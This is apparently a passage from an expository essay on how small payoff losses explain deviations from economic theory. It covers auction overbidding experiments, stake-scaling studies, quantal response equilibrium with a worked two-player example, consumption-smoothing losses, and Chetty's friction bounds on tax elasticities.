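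Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, argued that the expected payoff bidders gave up was a more natural test of the theory than the one researchers had used, the distance between actual and predicted bids. By that standard, he concluded, the evidence was too weak to reject the simple models. The losses were a few cents per auction. His critics later put the median loss in comparable experiments at between 4 and 8 cents, which they described as about the same as Harrison's figures.

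In 1992 the *American Economic Review* published several responses to Harrison, including *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* by Cox, Smith and Walker (1992), whose experiments he had criticized. They objected that no gap in expected utility is small in itself, because utility has no natural unit. They accepted that dollar losses can help researchers design experiments, but thought Harrison's figures were uninformative even for that, because he reported only medians. The median bidder will probably lose anyway, and so gives up little by bidding badly. The economist Daniel Friedman made the same point more sharply, writing that by Harrison's reasoning the losses would look negligible even if four or more people all bid at random between zero and their own value.

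Cox and colleagues also reported that, in one series of experiments, bidders earned an average of $22.48 per experiment but would have earned $48.42 if they had bid as the risk-neutral theory predicts. In an experiment with five bidders, 20 auctions and higher payoffs, bidders earned $42.30 instead of $119.28.

These totals look too large to fit Harrison's account because they measure something different. They seem to combine all the bidders in an experiment and compare them with a group in which everyone bids the risk-neutral amount. In the four-bidder example, each person earns an average of 50 cents per auction if everyone bids 75% of their value, and 30 cents if everyone bids 85%. But someone who switches back to 75% while the others stay at 85% earns 34 cents. Each bidder therefore loses about 4 cents from their own overbidding and the other 16 cents from their rivals' overbidding. As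 in Akerlof and Yellen's model, the individual losses are small although the effect on the group is large.

### Raising the stakes

If people overbid because it costs them little, they should overbid less when it costs more. To test this, experimenters can multiply the winner's profit by a constant. Cox and colleagues had tripled it in earlier experiments, with no significant effect on bids. Smith and Walker (1993), in *Rewards, Experience and Decision Costs in First Price Auctions*, multiplied payoffs by 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20, so that a risk-neutral participant could earn up to $250. Bids rose slightly but not significantly relative to values, and their scatter fell significantly.

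Higher stakes made people more consistent but did not remove their tendency to overbid. Smith and Walker consider this consistent with a model in which people balance the reward against the effort of deciding. Multiplying all payoffs by 20 leaves each loss the same share of the payoff range, so the participants who became more careful must have been responding to the absolute amount of money. This suggests that part of ε reflects the effort of thinking, which does not scale with payoffs.

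The same pattern appears outside auctions. *Monetary Rewards and Decision Cost in Experimental Economics* (Smith and Walker, 1993) surveyed 31 studies and found that higher rewards reduced the variance around the predicted outcome in nearly all cases and, in several studies, also moved the average toward the prediction. Cox and colleagues cite a 1960 bargaining experiment by Siegel and Fouraker as an early example. When the experimenters increased the payoff difference between the predicted outcome and its neighbors, the results varied much less, although the prediction held at both levels.

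If small stakes don't explain the overbidding, the bidders may be risk-averse. A bidder whose utility is the square root of profit should bid about 86% of their value in the four-bidder auction, because a higher bid makes a small profit more likely. This bid appears to lose several cents per auction if we assume the bidder cares only about expected money, but it maximizes their expected utility. Multiplying all payoffs by the same factor doesn't change this bidder's best bid, which fits the experiments.

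This explanation has some independent support. Cox and colleagues describe a study by W. V. Harlow that compared overbidding with four other measures of risk aversion, including a blood test and choices between gambles, and found that all five were positively correlated.

But risk aversion doesn't explain everything. John Kagel and Alvin Roth pointed out in their own 1992 comment that people also bid too much in auctions where the best bid doesn't depend on attitudes to risk. Cox and colleagues agreed, and had already tested a model in which people enjoy winning for its own sake. Risk aversion also doesn't explain why, when their value is low, a minority of participants bid nothing or bid above their value. Cox and colleagues call these "throwaway" bids and think the bidders don't take such auctions seriously. In the four-bidder example, someone with a value of $2 can expect to earn only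 0.4 cents from the best bid, so bidding zero costs almost nothing.

Cox and colleagues conclude more generally that people must care about something besides money, such as effort, if the size of a loss affects what they do. Someone who exactly maximized money would choose the best bid however small its advantage over the alternatives. On this view, bidders who nearly maximize money are exactly maximizing a slightly different objective.

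Changing how much errors in one direction cost relative to errors in the other is a more informative test than multiplying all payoffs by the same amount. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, designed two auctions, with overbidding costing less in one than in the other. People overbid in both, but more often where it cost less. So bidders respond to the size of the loss, but something else also pushes their bids up.

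Evidence from outside the laboratory is similar. In *Bidding Behavior and Decision Costs in Field Experiments*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2000) sold nearly $10,000 worth of sports cards in sealed-bid auctions. Bidders behaved more strategically for cards worth about $70 than for cards worth about $3, as the theory predicts, and those with more experience of such auctions also behaved more strategically. The bidders were real buyers, but a $70 card differs from a $3 card in more than price, so the comparison is less clean than one that changes only the payoff scale.

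Small losses are often compatible with a wide range of behavior in other games too. In *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*, Levine and Fudenberg (1997) calculated how much players lost compared with the best they could have done. Average losses ranged from $0.03 to $0.64 per player, with between $2 and $30 at stake. Losses this small implied a narrow range of outcomes in only one of the three experiments they examined. They also argue that some apparent errors are reasonable, because players who learn only from what they have seen can't know how opponents would have responded to choices they never tried.

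### Predicting behavior from value gaps

A bound of ε on a player's gap tells us which choices are possible but not how likely each one is. A quantal response equilibrium gives the probabilities. Each player chooses better strategies more often than worse ones, with probabilities that depend on the strategies' expected utilities, and expects the other players to do the same. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined this equilibrium and proved that it exists. The usual version uses the same exponential formula as the Boltzmann choosers in the shutdown theorems, where a higher β means fewer errors.

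In one game, Ann chooses Up or Down while Bob chooses Left or Right. Ann gets 9 for Up and Left, 1 for Down and Right, and nothing otherwise. Bob gets 1 whenever Ann gets nothing. In the Nash equilibrium, Ann must make Bob indifferent between his options, so she chooses each of hers half the time. Bob must make Ann indifferent, so he chooses Left only 10% of the time. Oddly, the size of Ann's larger prize affects only Bob's equilibrium behavior. If it were 1 instead of 9, Ann would still choose Up half the time.

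| β | Ann chooses Up | Bob chooses Left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 3 | 80% | 15% |
| 10 | 61% | 10% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 10% |

When players make errors, Ann's prize does affect her choices, because Bob sometimes chooses Left by mistake and this makes Up much more attractive to her. At β = 1, Ann chooses the worse option 11% of the time and Bob does so 31% of the time, because Ann loses 2.1 from a mistake and Bob loses only 0.8. Their average losses are nearly the same, at 0.23 for Ann and 0.25 for Bob.

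Quantal response equilibrium lets researchers use differences in expected payoff between actions to predict how often people will choose each one. McKelvey and Palfrey estimated the model's error parameter from several existing experiments by finding the value that made the observed choices most likely. They also proved that, in the exponential version, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium as errors vanish, and that in almost all games this process selects a single one.

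*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), also by McKelvey and Palfrey, extends the idea to games with several moves. It treats each decision as if a separate player made it, so the chance of an error depends on the value gap at that point, not on the gap measured from the start. In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting earns a player 2 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates and 1 more if not. Each player cooperates there about 23% of the time at β = 1, but less than 1% of the time at β = 5.

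The method relies heavily on the assumed pattern of errors. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that without further assumptions, a quantal response equilibrium can fit any distribution of behavior in any game of this simple type, even with strong restrictions placed on the errors in advance. A good fit is therefore weak evidence by itself.

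One response is to require that people are always more likely to choose a better option and never become less likely to choose an option when it improves. *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* uses a matching game like Ann and Bob's to show that such conditions strongly restrict the data the model allows, even without the exponential formula. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, a later refinement, adds conditions that treat players and actions alike, and its predictions still include those of the exponential version. A fair test is to estimate β in one set of games and predict behavior in another. Goeree and colleagues come close to this, since their estimates of noise and risk aversion were consistent across their two treatments.

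Errors that depend on losses don't have to be symmetrical, so noise alone can shift the average choice. In the four-bidder auction, however, it would probably shift bids the wrong way. For a bidder with a value of $8, bidding 80 cents too much costs 13 cents and bidding 80 cents too little costs only 9, so cheap errors should mostly be underbids. Kagel and Roth had suggested errors of perception as an explanation. Cox and colleagues asked why such errors should nearly always be upward, which is a good objection to noise as the whole explanation.

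Goeree and colleagues found that a model with both noise and risk aversion matched the average bids and their distribution very well. A model with noise and a "joy of winning" fitted reasonably well, but significantly worse. A third version, in which people misjudge probabilities, was essentially equivalent to risk aversion in this setting, so the data don't distinguish the two.

Other systematic errors come from mistaken beliefs. *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions* reports an experiment in which the object was worth the same to everyone, but each bidder had only partial information about its value. Bidders with low signals bid too much, while those with higher signals bid close to the object's value. A model with noise alone roughly reproduced this pattern, but models that also included mistaken beliefs about the other bidders fitted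 better. *Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 2008), a survey of experiments since 1995, discusses regret as another possible cause of bidding above the risk-neutral prediction, though economists had not settled on one explanation after two decades.

### How little consumers lose

Outside the laboratory, economists have to calculate the stakes of a decision because they can't set them. According to the permanent income theory, households base their spending on their expected long-run income, so they should save in good times and borrow in bad ones. Cochrane (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption*, calculated that a household would typically lose less than 10 cents to $1 per quarter by simply spending its income each period.

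A rough calculation shows why the loss is so small. Suppose a household spends $5,000 per quarter on average, and its utility is the logarithm of its spending. If its spending varies by 1% around the average, it loses about ½ × 0.01² × $5,000, or 25 cents per quarter. Total income and consumption in an economy fluctuate only slightly, so even a crude rule does almost as well as the best plan.

Many tests of the theory check whether people change their consumption when they learn about a future payment or only when it arrives. According to Cochrane, adjusting "when you get the check rather than when you get the news" can cost a few cents. He proposes treating the range of behavior that causes only trivial losses as "economic standard errors". A test should reject the theory only if behavior falls outside that range, just as a statistical test requires a result larger than chance would produce.

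His estimates come from the environments assumed in tests on aggregate data. An individual household's income may vary much more than national income. If the household above let its spending vary by 20%, it would lose about $100 per quarter. So the small figures show that aggregate data can't reliably distinguish careful planners from people who follow a simple rule, not that real families lose almost nothing by spending whatever they earn.

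Departures from optimal consumption that cause little loss are also systematic. Campbell and Mankiw (1989), in *Consumption, Income and Interest Rates*, found that when people can expect total income to rise by 1%, consumption rises by about 0.5%, although in theory people should already have adjusted their spending. They suggest that some consumers follow a rule of thumb of spending their current income. A shared rule like this would affect national figures, whereas random mistakes by millions of households would largely cancel out.

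### How people respond to taxes

Economists also need to know how much people change their working hours when taxes change. They usually express this as an elasticity, the percentage change in hours for a 1% change in take-home pay. Studies of individual workers often give different estimates from comparisons of whole economies. *Bounds on Elasticities With Optimization Frictions* (Chetty, 2012) examines how much of the difference could come from people who don't bother to adjust.

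His method replaces a single estimate with a range that depends on the observed response, the size of the price change and the degree of friction, measured as the utility people lose by not choosing optimally. In a simple version, suppose the best number of hours has an elasticity of e with respect to pay. Working a proportion d too many or too few hours then costs d²/(2e) of earnings. Someone who ignores a pay change of size Δ is off by eΔ and loses eΔ²/2. With an elasticity of 0.33 and a 10% change in pay, the loss is only 0.17% of earnings.

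Suppose people tolerate losses of up to 1% of earnings, and hours rise by 2% after a 20% rise in take-home pay, so the observed elasticity is 0.1. People may have worked too many hours before the change and too few after it, or the other way round. If we treat the percentages as logarithms, every true elasticity from about 0.005 to 2.2 is consistent with the data. If pay rose by 60% and the observed elasticity were still 0.1, the range would shrink to about 0.03 to 0.40. People lose more by ignoring a large change, so their responses to large changes are much better evidence of what they want. A larger sample makes the measured response more precise but doesn't narrow this range.

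Chetty finds that people in the studies he reviews would typically lose less than 1% of earnings by ignoring the tax changes. Small frictions can therefore explain why studies of individuals and of whole economies disagree. After pooling existing estimates and allowing for frictions, he estimates an elasticity of 0.33 for the hours of people who work and 0.25 for whether people work at all. These Hicksian elasticities leave out the effect of being richer or poorer after the change.

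Frictions affect estimates for hours much more than estimates for whether people work. People can adjust their hours gradually, so they lose little when their hours are slightly off. Whether to work is an all-or-nothing choice, so a mistake can lose them much more. Among people for whom a 10% rise in take-home pay makes a job worth taking, the gain from taking it ranges from almost nothing to nearly 10% of earnings. If these gains are evenly spread, they average 5%, which is 30 times the loss from ignoring the same pay rise when choosing hours.

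Chetty's calculation shows that small frictions could account for the disagreement, but the bounds don't identify why people fail to adjust. Inattention and the difficulty of changing jobs would produce the same gap. In either case, the error is probably systematic, because people who don't adjust keep their old hours. This makes the measured response too small whether taxes rise or fall.
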